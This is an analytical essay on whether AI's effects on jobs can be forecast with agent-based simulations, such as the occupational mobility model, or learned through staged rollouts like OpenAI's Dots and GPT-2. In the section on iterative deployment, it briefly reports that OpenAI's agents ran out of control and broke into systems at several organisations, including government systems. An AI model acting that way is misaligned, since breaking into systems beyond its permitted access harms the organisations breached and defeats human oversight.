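# Forecasting the societal effects of AI or learning them through staged rollout

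## The question and its terms

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) regularly decide whether to release a new system to millions of people. They decide before anyone has seen how that system affects jobs, the information people rely on, or institutions such as courts, schools and tax offices. Developers, economists and governments disagree about how to learn these effects. Some want to forecast them with computer simulations of the economy, while others expect to learn them only by releasing AI in stages and watching what happens.

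OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, made a decision of this kind on 2 December 2026, when it opened its "Dots" to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user without step-by-step instruction. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts the user connects. The uses listed at the launch in September included scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and budgeting (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, 2026), which is work that secretaries and office clerks do for a living.

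Suppose someone at OpenAI or in a labour ministry had wanted to know on 1 December how Dots would affect those clerks. OpenAI had learned from two months of use by subscribers on the $100 plan, and Forlini quotes it as saying that these users helped make Dots "even more reliable [and] more capable". But knowing that Dots is reliable does not answer the question about the clerks, who may never use it. A spillover is an effect of AI use on people or firms that do not use it themselves. The economy-wide effect is the total after prices, wages, competitors and workers have adjusted.

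The societal effects of AI can differ greatly from what a single user sees. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example in which a Dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. That user gains $300, but if millions of users have such an agent, shops may drop price matching for everyone, including customers without an agent. A complaints office or a news site that planned for human visitors could be similarly surprised.

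### Four kinds of claim about the future

The claim that AI will take clerical jobs can mean any of four things, and evidence that refutes one may not weaken another.

The boldest kind is an unconditional forecast, which states what will happen, with a date and a way to check it. An example is "In 2035 the United States will have at least 4 percent fewer office and administrative support jobs than in 2025, by the official count." For forecasts that give a probability, *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) recommends scoring rules such as the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the fall in clerical jobs an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not,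 while one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Telling skill from luck takes an average over many forecasts.

Lee points out that nobody may be able to judge a forecast about clerical work properly for several years, and that the relevant numbers may shift even then. A forecast can also get total employment right but miss wages, hours or which workers lose most. Total employment combines gains in some occupations with losses in others. For example, in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that medical secretaries will gain 35,300 jobs over the decade while customer service representatives lose 153,700.

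The 4 percent in the example comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which does not offer it as a forecast. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) show office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0 percent from a base of roughly 19 million, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. According to a technical note, the figures describe what would follow from stated assumptions, including full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with past experience. They are therefore conditional projections, which succeed if the results follow from the conditions. A fair test either waits for a world in which the conditions hold or reruns the calculation with the conditions that came about.

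The obvious weakness of a projection is that its author can blame the assumptions if it fails. The Bureau acknowledges that if technology advances much faster than it has historically, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It has no data on how AI's productivity gains would differ between industries, and it declines to guess. Readers can still easily overlook the assumptions. Students, career counsellors and state agencies use these figures to choose courses and allocate training money, which comes close to treating them as forecasts. The World Bank's climate portal treats a projection as a prediction once somebody calls it "most likely".

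A scenario describes a possible future, which planners do not claim is the most likely one. A state labour department might suppose that by 2029 most large employers use AI agents for scheduling, data entry and routine letters, and no longer replace clerks who leave. It would then estimate how many people would claim unemployment benefit in the worst-hit counties and whether the benefit office could cope. The scenario succeeds if it is coherent and leads the department to a better plan, even if 2029 turns out differently. A set of scenarios fails if events fall outside all of them and the plans fail too. The United Nations' climate panel uses baseline scenarios in this way to show what emissions would be without further policy, and describes them as "not intended to be predictions of the future" (IPCC, 2014). But the term is used loosely. The Bureau calls its own projection "a potential scenario",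 so it is safer to check what a statement about the future assumes and how likely it is claimed to be than to rely on its label.

An early warning is a claim that a measurement has begun to move now, and that it tends to move before serious damage. A good warning comes while there is still time to act, and it rarely gives a false alarm or misses real trouble. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that unemployment among US office and administrative support workers was 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier. That rise is a weak warning so far. The rate was still below that for all workers, and Emily Rolen, an economist at the Bureau, said that productivity-enhancing technology had limited demand for office staff over several rounds of projections, so the rise may be part of an older decline. The Bureau's projected fall also averages only about 75,000 jobs a year, or about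 0.4 percent of the group, and a change that small is hard to detect in monthly surveys.

### What an agent-based model is

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors follow rules and interact, and the modeller observes the combined result. The "agents" are simulated people or firms, not AI agents such as Dots.

A toy model of clerical work shows the steps. The modeller first creates the actors, for example 2,000 firms and 100,000 clerks. Each firm has a size, a wage bill and a record of whether it uses an AI agent. Each clerk has an age, a wage and an employer, if any. The modeller then sets rules for how they behave. A firm adopts the AI agent when the saving exceeds the price and at least two of its competitors have adopted, and from then on it leaves vacancies unfilled. A clerk without work applies for five jobs a month and, after half a year, accepts lower pay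 or tries another occupation. The computer runs the model month by month, and the actors affect one another. As firms leave vacancies unfilled, more clerks are looking for work, which pushes down wages and reduces how much the next firm would save by adopting. After 120 simulated months the modeller counts the clerks in work, a total that results from these interactions and that no rule specified.

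Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, give the general form, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

*x*(*i*,*t*), *y*(*t*) ~ *P*(past *x*, past *y*, *a*(*i*), *θ*)

Here *x*(*i*,*t*) is the state of actor *i* at time *t*, such as a clerk's wage, and *a*(*i*) stands for that actor's fixed traits. The term *y*(*t*) covers anything common to the whole model, such as the average wage, and *θ* stands for the constants that govern everyone's behaviour. *P* is a probability distribution, so two runs from the same start can end differently, and modellers usually report the spread over many runs. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Each household has a location and a race, and it moves if the share of its neighbours who are of the same race falls below its tolerance threshold. Sharply divided neighbourhoods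 can form even when every household would accept living in a mixed one.

Fitting a trend does not require a simulation. An analyst takes office employment from 2015 to 2025, finds the line that fits best and extends it to 2035. The Bureau's method is far more elaborate, but it also projects historical relationships forward. A trend can be accurate for years and is easy to check. But an analyst can't use it to estimate what would happen to clerks if the price of an AI agent fell from $100 to $20 a month, because it doesn't represent prices, firms or individual clerks. With the simulation, the modeller can change the price and run the model again.

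The answer is a projection conditional on the model's rules. If real firms dismiss clerks at once where simulated firms wait for them to leave, the model will be wrong however many actors it contains. Conventional economic models also include prices and wages, but they typically solve for an equilibrium, a state in which supply matches demand. An agent-based model computes each month from the months before and need not reach one. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona concede that this freedom can make the rules look arbitrary, especially in earlier models that served as thought experiments. As a remedy, they propose models that take each actor's starting state from real records, or that follow actual statistics through time, so that others can check the models against figures the modeller did not use.

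### Two kinds of staged rollout

A staged rollout is release in steps, with observation between them. The steps can run along two different lines.

In one kind of staged rollout, everybody gets a weaker version first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. According to the forum post *Staged release*, a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came out in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. With the May version, OpenAI also published sample texts from all four sizes, so that people could learn, and programs could be trained, to recognise machine-written text before the strongest model was public. The order mattered because anyone could copy the released models, and OpenAI could not recall the copies.

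In the other kind, a few people get the full system first. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots went to $100 subscribers in September, to selected $20 subscribers in November and to all $20 subscribers in December. *Staged release* also describes a variant in which the developer at first withholds some functions, and argues that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

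In an ordinary product launch, the company tests the product beforehand, sells the same version to every willing buyer, and repairs faults afterwards. A staged rollout starts with a weaker model or with fewer users. Starting with a weaker model limits how much harm any one user can do or suffer, but the developer has to hope that lessons from it carry over to the stronger one. Starting with fewer users limits how many people a fault can affect, but the lessons then have to carry over to later users, who may differ from the first. OpenAI described its first Dots users as "power users" and "eager early adopters".

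Either way, the observations must be able to change the next step. If the wider release goes ahead whatever the first users experience, the rollout is an ordinary launch in which some users wait longer for access. Dots are a borderline case. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports two reasons that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave for starting small: the agents needed a lot of computing power, and a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people actually use them. OpenAI credited the December expansion to cheaper computing as well as to a better product. Developers do sometimes hold back a release over safety concerns, as OpenAI did with a newer model less than a day before it unveiled Dots, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). But that halt came before release, and a staged rollout also requires that the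 developer be able to halt between one group of users and the next.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty behind this question in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom do, because a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but slow and expensive to change by the time its effects are clear.

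Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see those problems, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. The same could happen with clerical work. Once employers have rebuilt their offices around AI agents and colleges have closed their secretarial courses, a government that regrets the result will have few easy remedies.

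Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, describe two responses to Collingridge's dilemma. Regulators can keep rules flexible enough to follow the evidence as it arrives, or people can try to predict, as early as possible, the futures a technology might bring. The two sides of the AI dispute favor roughly these two approaches. Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and preferred decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that he also advised keeping several technical options open and warned that competition narrows them. That warning applies to OpenAI and Meta as they compete to sell AI assistants.

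Croy objects that even people who follow this advice and learn by trial and error must make some predictions. Flexibility costs money, and they can't judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how often mistakes will happen and how severe they will be. Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever as complete as the example of 1908 suggests, since people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car.

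The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial countries have managed many new technologies well, often because the harm came through a familiar channel, such as a known pollutant. They have done worse where the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the technology's capabilities are broad and ill-defined. AI agents in office work fit both descriptions, so their effects will be hard to know early and hard to correct later.

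Advocates of simulation hold that agent-based models can supply enough knowledge early, while AI is still easy to change. Advocates of learning by deployment, including OpenAI, answer that only real use reveals AI's effects, so developers should release it in steps small enough to correct. Critics of testing AI on the public object that by the time real use reveals a harm, it has already reached people who never agreed to the experiment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes this danger as greater where developers deploy AI continuously in high-stakes work. Some hold that governments can prepare without a forecast by strengthening measures now, such as unemployment insurance, that would be useful in many different futures.

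## The view that simulation can forecast AI's effects

J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, is the best-known advocate of forecasting by simulation. He, Robert Axtell of George Mason University and Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London work in complexity economics, which studies economies as systems of interacting, adapting actors that need not be in equilibrium. They argue that standard models describe an economy in balance, or returning to it after a disturbance. A technology that removes work from some occupations and adds it to others pushes the economy out of balance, and most of the harm to workers occurs while it adjusts. Economists long lacked the data and computing power to simulate that adjustment in detail, but Farmer and his colleagues think both are now available.

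### The Federal Reserve's housing question

Farmer often begins with a story about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 2006, economists at its New York branch worried that the housing market was overheating, according to Lewton (2024) in New Scientist. They used their best model to estimate how a 20 percent fall in house prices would affect the economy, and the answer was "not much". *当标准经济学失灵* ("When Standard Economics Fails", 2026), a Caijing magazine article drawn from Farmer's book, identifies the model as FRB/US. It reports that average sale prices fell about 23 percent between January 2007 and January 2009, five million Americans lost their jobs and unemployment reached 10 percent. Farmer said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 305*) that the model had been wrong by a factor of 20.

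The economists had asked what would happen if prices fell by a certain amount. Prices then fell by about that much, so their projection could be tested, which is rare. Farmer says it failed because models of the time left out defaults by borrowers and firms, which economists knew were important but found too hard to include. Banks around the world held securities backed by American mortgages. When the securities lost their value, those banks stopped lending, and a model without defaults could not reproduce that.

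The story supports a narrower conclusion than the one Farmer draws from it. He blames the standard assumptions of economics, including equilibrium. But *Macroeconomics from the bottom up*, a short account from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes the Fed's model as projecting the past into the future. It treats equilibrium models as the main alternative, which had a different defect because they left out financial institutions. On that account, the Fed's economists went wrong by extrapolating and by leaving out a mechanism. An agent-based model would also have missed the crisis if nobody in it could default.

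### Why they simulate the adjustment

As Farmer describes the standard method, the economist gives each actor a goal to maximise, assumes equilibrium, and solves for the decisions that are best for each actor at once. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who favour simulation, acknowledge that this method has advantages. The equations are transparent, and the actors in the model work out a new best response when conditions change, so economists can apply it to unprecedented situations. But the method relies on simplifications, such as treating all households as a single typical household, which can hide sudden crises and differences between people.

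In a small simulation described in Farmer's *Quantitative agent-based models* (2025), share prices climb for years and then crash, in a cycle of roughly ten years that continues even when he switches off all outside shocks. The simulation has a bank that buys shares partly with borrowed money and a fund that buys shares when they look cheap. The bank follows the international Basel II rules on risk, borrowing more after calm periods and less after volatile ones. Suppose it has $10 of capital, owes $90, owns $100 of shares and aims to hold shares worth ten times its capital. If the shares lose 5 percent, the bank has $95 of shares and $5 of capital, so it holds 19 times its capital. To get back to ten, it has to sell $45 of shares, which pushes the price down further.

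When Farmer presented this model at the OECD, a discussant from the Bank for International Settlements objected that a bank with rational expectations would never produce such a cycle. Farmer asked in reply whether anyone believed that typical investors had understood what was coming before 2008. This is a good answer about 2008, but it means that the result depends on how far ahead people look, which a modeller has to establish from evidence in each new case.

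Housing markets can be out of balance. According to Farmer, American sellers typically ask about 5 percent more than comparable houses have sold for, and cut the price by about 10 percent if the house hasn't sold after a month or so. As a result, prices respond slowly. At times during the bubble, the Washington, DC, market had more than ten times as many buyers as sellers, and the imbalance reversed after the bubble burst. An economist who assumes that supply equals demand every month can't model such imbalances. Farmer's team found the sellers' pricing rule in estate agents' records and wrote it directly into a simulation.

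The case for doing this now rests on data and computing power. Farmer notes that computers are a billion times more powerful than when the economist Herbert Simon first argued for modelling people with limited foresight. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) also cite the growing supply of detailed administrative and commercial records. They present agent-based models mostly as a complement to conventional ones, and say that evidence should decide between the two where they compete. Farmer also points to forecasts of the Covid-19 recession as early evidence for the approach.

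### How the occupational mobility model works

The group's central example for automation is a model by del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, including Farmer, in *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021). It starts from a gap in the usual exposure measures. These score how much of an occupation's work a machine could do, but leave out where displaced workers can go next and who else will be applying for the same vacancies.

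The modellers first built a map of 464 US occupations. Using monthly survey data from January 2010 to January 2017, they counted how many people moved from each occupation to every other. If 1,000 people left an occupation and 80 became electricians, the link to electricians gets a share of 0.08. The model also uses the probability that a job changer stays in the same occupation. The preprint *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019) sets this at 0.55 for every occupation, a figure worked back from an estimate that 19 percent of American workers change occupation in a year. The remaining 0.45 is divided among the links, so the link to electricians has a weight of 0.45 × 0.08, or 0.036.

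The simulated workers then go through repeated rounds, each representing 6.75 weeks. A round begins with separations, the model's term for workers losing their jobs. Each round, a worker has a 1.6 percent chance of separation for reasons unrelated to automation, and employers open new vacancies equal to about 1.2 percent of their current workforce.

Automation changes these rates through each occupation's "target demand", the number of posts that employers want. The model compares this with the number of posts that exist, filled or vacant. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers and 50 vacancies, but employers want only 950 posts, so there are 100 too many. The model multiplies this excess by an adjustment speed of 0.16 and divides by the 1,000 workers, which adds 1.6 percentage points to each worker's chance of separation. Expected separations in that round roughly double, from 16 to 32.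 When employers want more posts than exist, the same rule opens extra vacancies.

Next, every unemployed worker sends exactly one application. The chance that a worker from occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is:

*q*(*i*,*j*) = *v*(*j*) × *A*(*i*,*j*) / Σ over *l* of *v*(*l*) × *A*(*i*,*l*)

Here *v*(*j*) is the number of vacancies in occupation *j*, and *A*(*i*,*j*) is the weight of the link from *i* to *j*. The denominator sums over every occupation *l*, including the worker's own, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Workers thus favour occupations that have many vacancies and that people in their occupation have often moved into.

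Each vacancy with applicants then goes to one of them at random. A vacancy without applicants stays open, and rejected workers try again in the next round. The preprint compares this to workers each dropping a ball into one of several urns, one per vacancy, and each employer drawing a ball. Because some vacancies get several applicants and others get none, the same occupation can have both open vacancies and unemployed workers. If *s* applications fall at random on *v* vacancies, and the numbers are large, about *v*(1 − *e*^(−*s*/*v*)) of the vacancies get at least one application and can be filled.

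### A worked example

Suppose 100 people from occupation A are out of work. Occupations A and C have 20 vacancies each and B has 60, so there is one vacancy for every worker. The link weights from A are 0.5 to A itself, 0.1 to B and 0.4 to C. Multiplying vacancies by weights gives 10, 6 and 8, which add up to 24. The chance of applying within A is therefore 10/24, or about 42 percent.

| Occupation | Vacancies | Link weight from A | Applications | People hired | Vacancies still open |
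|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.5 | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 0.4 | 33 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 54 | 46 |

After one round, 54 people have work and 46 don't, although 46 vacancies are still open. Forty of those vacancies are in B, which few people from A have ever entered. Only a quarter of the workers apply to B, even though an application there has an 82 percent chance of success, compared with 42 percent in A.

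If mobility were unrestricted, the workers would apply in proportion to vacancies, sending 20, 60 and 20 applications, and about 63 would find work. The other 37 would miss out only because some workers apply for the same vacancy. The link weights therefore reduce the number of people who find work in this round by nine.

The same arithmetic shows how automation can hurt people whose jobs machines cannot do. Suppose occupation C also has ten unemployed workers, who apply only within C. If they are the only applicants for the 20 vacancies, each has about a 79 percent chance of being hired. If 33 applications also arrive from A, that chance falls to 41 percent. Someone who looked only at C's exposure score would not expect this spillover.

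### What the simulations produced

In the full model, before any automation, unemployment settles at 5.3 percent when workers change jobs in the real pattern and at 4.1 percent when they can move equally easily between all occupations. Restricted mobility raises unemployment by 29 percent, which the preprint reports as roughly 25 percent.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues then added automation to the model, using scores from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. The accuracy of those scores is a separate matter. Unemployment rose to a peak of 6.7 percent with the real pattern of job changes, but only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent when workers could move freely between occupations. Long-term unemployment, which lasts more than 27 weeks, rose from 2.1 to 2.6 percent of workers in the first case and barely moved in the second. The total number of jobs that employers wanted stayed the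 same throughout. The extra unemployment arose because unemployed workers and vacancies were in different places on the map of occupations.

The results for single occupations are more surprising. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation score of about 0.72, so they lose the same proportion of demand. Over the period of automation, long-term unemployment rises by 21 percent among dispatchers but falls by about 17 percent among pharmacy aides, who can move relatively easily into occupations where demand is growing. These are relative changes, so if 2 percent of dispatchers had been out of work for more than half a year, that share would rise to about 2.4 percent. Electricians and childcare workers score below 0.2, yet their long-term unemployment rises because displaced workers from nearby occupations compete for their vacancies. A labour ministry that allocated retraining money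 by automation score alone would treat dispatchers and pharmacy aides alike and overlook childcare workers.

The effects in the preprint's model also change over time. During automation, unemployment among electricians falls at first because employers want more of them, then rises as workers who have lost jobs in neighbouring occupations begin to apply. An economist who compared only the start and the end would miss this reversal. They would also miss nearly all the change in aggregate unemployment, which settles at 5.1 percent, slightly below where it began. This is the strongest support in the model for the view that the adjustment itself needs to be simulated.

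The modellers suspected that unemployment rose because neighbouring occupations have similar automation scores, so the jobs some workers could move to were also shrinking. They tested this by randomly shuffling the scores among occupations, and the results supported their explanation. They also added links between occupations that share work activities, to represent retraining, and found that this could reduce the harm.

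### How far the assumptions decide the results

The rise in unemployment depends heavily on the automation scores. When the modellers replaced Frey and Osborne's scores with estimates by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of how suitable each occupation is for machine learning, automation no longer noticeably changed total unemployment. Brynjolfsson's scores are similar for most occupations, so they shift little demand between them, while Frey and Osborne's vary widely and shift much more. Restricted mobility tends to hurt low-wage occupations most with Frey and Osborne's scores, but not with Brynjolfsson's. The finding that occupations with similar scores can fare differently is more robust, because it holds with both sets of scores.

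Both sets of scores come from outside the simulation, and the modellers use them in a way their creators did not intend. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that an occupation is technically automatable. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat a probability of 0.72 as 72 percent of the occupation's working hours disappearing, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They spread the change over 30 years, with most of it happening within about ten. In the preprint's simulations, faster change produced a higher peak in unemployment.

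The model does not include the price of AI, firms' decisions to adopt it, or their customers' responses, so a ministry could not use it to estimate how many clerks employers will want once an AI agent costs $20 a month. The ministry would have to supply that number itself, and the simulation would then show where the displaced clerks might go.

Other modellers have tried to generate job losses within the simulation. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) models a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and firms hire and dismiss both. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person. The rise is smaller with cheaper AI because firms can lower their costs and expand. How many jobs people lose depends on demand elasticity, the degree to which customers buy more when prices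 fall. Fofanah's figures imply a simulated market of only about 300 people, so they are weak evidence of the size of any effect in the United States. But they show that demand elasticity, which is absent from the occupational mobility model, can reverse the expected relation between the price of AI and the number of jobs lost.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also hold the total number of jobs constant in their main runs by shortening everyone's working hours. If two occupations have 100 workers each, and automation removes 70 percent of the hours in one and 10 percent in the other, 120 of the original 200 units of work remain. The modellers share these among 200 people, each working 60 percent of the old hours, so the occupations end up with 50 and 150 jobs. They justify this by noting that, over the long run, working hours have fallen substantially while unemployment has shown no trend.

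That may prove a good guide to AI, but the modellers assume an answer to whether AI will reduce total employment, which is one of the main things people want to learn from a forecast. The preprint includes runs in which total demand ends 5 percent higher or 5 percent lower. Unemployment moves in the expected direction, and the change in total demand also affects occupations with low automation scores, which change much less in the main runs.

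The map of occupations is also fixed, so no occupation appears or vanishes, and the links keep their 2010–2017 weights for all 30 years. Those weights record moves that people made, which depended on the jobs then available as well as on skills. If few clerks became electricians in those years, perhaps few electricians' jobs were open to them. The modellers acknowledge that making a move is different from being willing to apply for a job. They report that moves in the simulation correlate at 0.97 with the real ones. This shows that the model preserves the old pattern, but it doesn't show that AI will preserve it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that large job losses in well-connected groups of occupations could break up the routes people now use to change careers. AI tools might also open new routes by helping people do work for which they have little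 training.

The model also leaves out wages. In the worked example, employers in B with 40 open vacancies would probably raise pay or accept less experienced applicants, and more people would move to B. Without wages, the model is likely to exaggerate how long a mismatch lasts. The modellers left them out partly because they would have needed vacancy figures for each occupation, which were not public. Leaving out geography probably makes mismatches look shorter than they would be, since a simulated worker can take a job anywhere in the country without moving house. The model treats all the workers in an occupation alike, with no age, savings or family, so it cannot show which dispatchers would suffer most.

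The model is mainly tested against the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when vacancies are plentiful. Plotted over several years, the two rates trace a loop, because unemployment is higher during a recovery than it was at the same vacancy rate during the recession. The simulation reproduces the American loop of 2008 to 2018. However, the modellers chose the rates of separation and vacancy opening to produce this match, so it is a test of fit, not an out-of-sample test. According to the preprint, swapping those two rates makes the loop run backwards. The preprint also notes that some equilibrium models produce a loop in the right direction, so the match doesn't favour simulation over them. In the 2021 paper, the modellers acknowledge that they may be overfitting, or matching accidents of one decade. When they set the rates by another method, the exact figures changed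 but the broad results held.

### What the model can support, and the modellers' reply

With these inputs, the model supports conditional projections, but not an unconditional forecast that unemployment will reach 6.7 percent. A careful projection would be that if automation reduced demand in line with Frey and Osborne's scores, and the total number of jobs stayed the same, dispatchers would face more long-term unemployment than pharmacy aides. This ordering is more reliable than the percentages, which changed slightly between the preprint and the published paper. Planners could also use the model to build scenarios, for example to see which occupations a retraining scheme should connect.

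The modellers largely agree, and write in their paper that accurate predictions would require calibrating the model better and including wages in it. Axtell and Farmer likewise describe every run of an agent-based model as an if-then statement.

They still consider such statements useful. In the abstract of a later chapter, *Beyond Efficiency*, del Rio-Chanona, Frank and colleagues argue that simulation is most valuable in periods of disruption, because governments can try out policies in a model before they impose them on people. A conditional answer may be enough for that. A ministry choosing between two retraining schemes needs to know which would work better under a range of assumptions about AI, and it can run the model for each.

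They also answer that the missing pieces can be added one at a time. In *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil*, Berryman, Bücker and colleagues (2025) built a version of the map in which each point is an occupation in a particular region. They used it to study paths of economic growth and again found that occupations with the same change in demand had different unemployment, depending on their neighbours. This is encouraging for the central idea, though the result is still simulated. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) addresses the calibration problem by using machine learning to estimate the original model's settings.

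Critics often complain that an agent-based model with enough adjustable settings can produce any result. On The Jim Rutt Show, Farmer called this a valid criticism of much past work. He said that about three independent combinations of settings usually control nearly everything a model does, and that modellers should test every part they can measure. For the Washington housing model, his team set each part using records specific to that part, without looking at the price history the model was meant to reproduce. The occupational mobility model meets this standard only partly. Its map comes from such records, but its modellers fitted the separation and vacancy rates to the Beveridge curve and had no data for the adjustment speed, although the preprint reports that the results hardly depend on it.

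Economists also raise the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that rules estimated from past behaviour fail when a new policy or technology gives people reason to behave differently. Farmer replies that modellers can let simulated people learn, or give them rules that adapt by themselves, such as "imitate the best". That is a reasonable answer for models built this way, but the occupational mobility model is not one of them. Its simulated workers respond to vacancies but never learn, so a clerk in the thirtieth year of automation weighs the alternatives just as clerks did in 2010–2017.

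Farmer's last argument is that economists have spent far less time on agent-based models than on conventional ones. He compares the field with weather forecasting, which took about 80 years of investment to become precise. The Caijing article reports his view that with suitable funding, more accurate agent-based models of the economy could be ready in five years or less. Farmer is also chief scientist of Macrocosm, a company that aims to put these methods into practice. Funding could certainly pay for better records of vacancies, wages and job changes. But the occupational mobility model depends most on how many clerks, dispatchers or pharmacy aides employers will want once they have an AI system that nobody has yet used at work, and it is less clear that funding could provide that number.

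## The view that only deployment teaches

The occupational mobility model needs an estimate of how many clerks employers will want once they have an AI agent. OpenAI holds that nobody can know such effects until people use the agent. Sam Altman repeated this view at the DealBook Summit in November 2026. He said the only way the company knows to make AI safe is to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times. By then OpenAI's agents had run out of control and broken into systems at several organisations, including government systems and the AI platform Hugging Face, and Altman described the break-ins as lessons.

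OpenAI releases successive models so that it and society can learn from real use, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman recalls in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the policy was controversial at first. He now counts it among the company's best decisions and says it has become the industry standard.

### How the argument runs

Proponents of this view argue that use reveals problems that tests miss. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the results. OpenAI's staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with a programming model called Codex, for malicious software. But they stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to use the models for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had also capped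 the length of the texts GPT-3 would write, because earlier influence campaigns relied on long articles. A pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and the staff came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

In a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI generally smarter than humans, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy less powerful versions first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". A mistake with a weak model should do less harm than the same mistake with a strong one. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan without experience.

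Small steps are also supposed to give the rest of society time to adjust. The 2023 statement describes a gradual transition in which people try the systems, the economy adapts and governments write rules "while the stakes are relatively low". Altman (2026) restated this in April in *Our principles*, writing that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability. He added that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company may sometimes have to solve serious problems with governments before it goes further.

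All of this assumes that AI improves gradually, a premise OpenAI set out in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden break, in which case developers could prepare only by practising on today's weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so developers can learn from each system how to handle the next. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

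### What the evidence from GPT-3 supports

The policy combines the claims that OpenAI learns how people misuse its models, that society learns to adapt, and that the effects of AI on society become known. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others.

The GPT-3 experience is good evidence for the claim about misuse. OpenAI's staff wrote down what they feared, watched what happened and changed their rules. The evidence has gaps, because they could count only the misuse they detected and could not know how much a longer period of testing would have found. But it's hard to see how a laboratory test would have revealed the trade in medical spam.

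OpenAI offers much less evidence for the claim about adaptation. Altman wrote in 2025 that the world had done a good job so far of mitigating the downsides, but he gave no measure of this. A fair test might take similar schools, only some of which had spent a year with a weak chatbot, and compare how well they coped when a stronger one arrived.

On societal effects, the 2022 document is closer to evidence against the policy. After almost two years of use, OpenAI knew of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, and of some jobs lost and created. But it wrote that "we lack a good understanding of the net effects", and that its internal studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. The requests that a copywriter sends to GPT-3 don't show OpenAI whether the copywriter's client has stopped hiring a freelancer. To study such effects, OpenAI published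 a research agenda on the labour market and asked outside economists for help, which suggests that its own usage records were not enough.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The policy grew out of GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) reported that GPT-2 could write coherent passages of a page or more, and that about half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. The company released only the smallest version and promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

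Some researchers thought this a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. The plan to release larger versions in stages came only in May, when OpenAI also began to share the unreleased versions with selected partners. By August it had listed agreements with four institutions and the task of each. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon looked for bias in its output. The University of Texas tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned, or trained further on a chosen set of documents.

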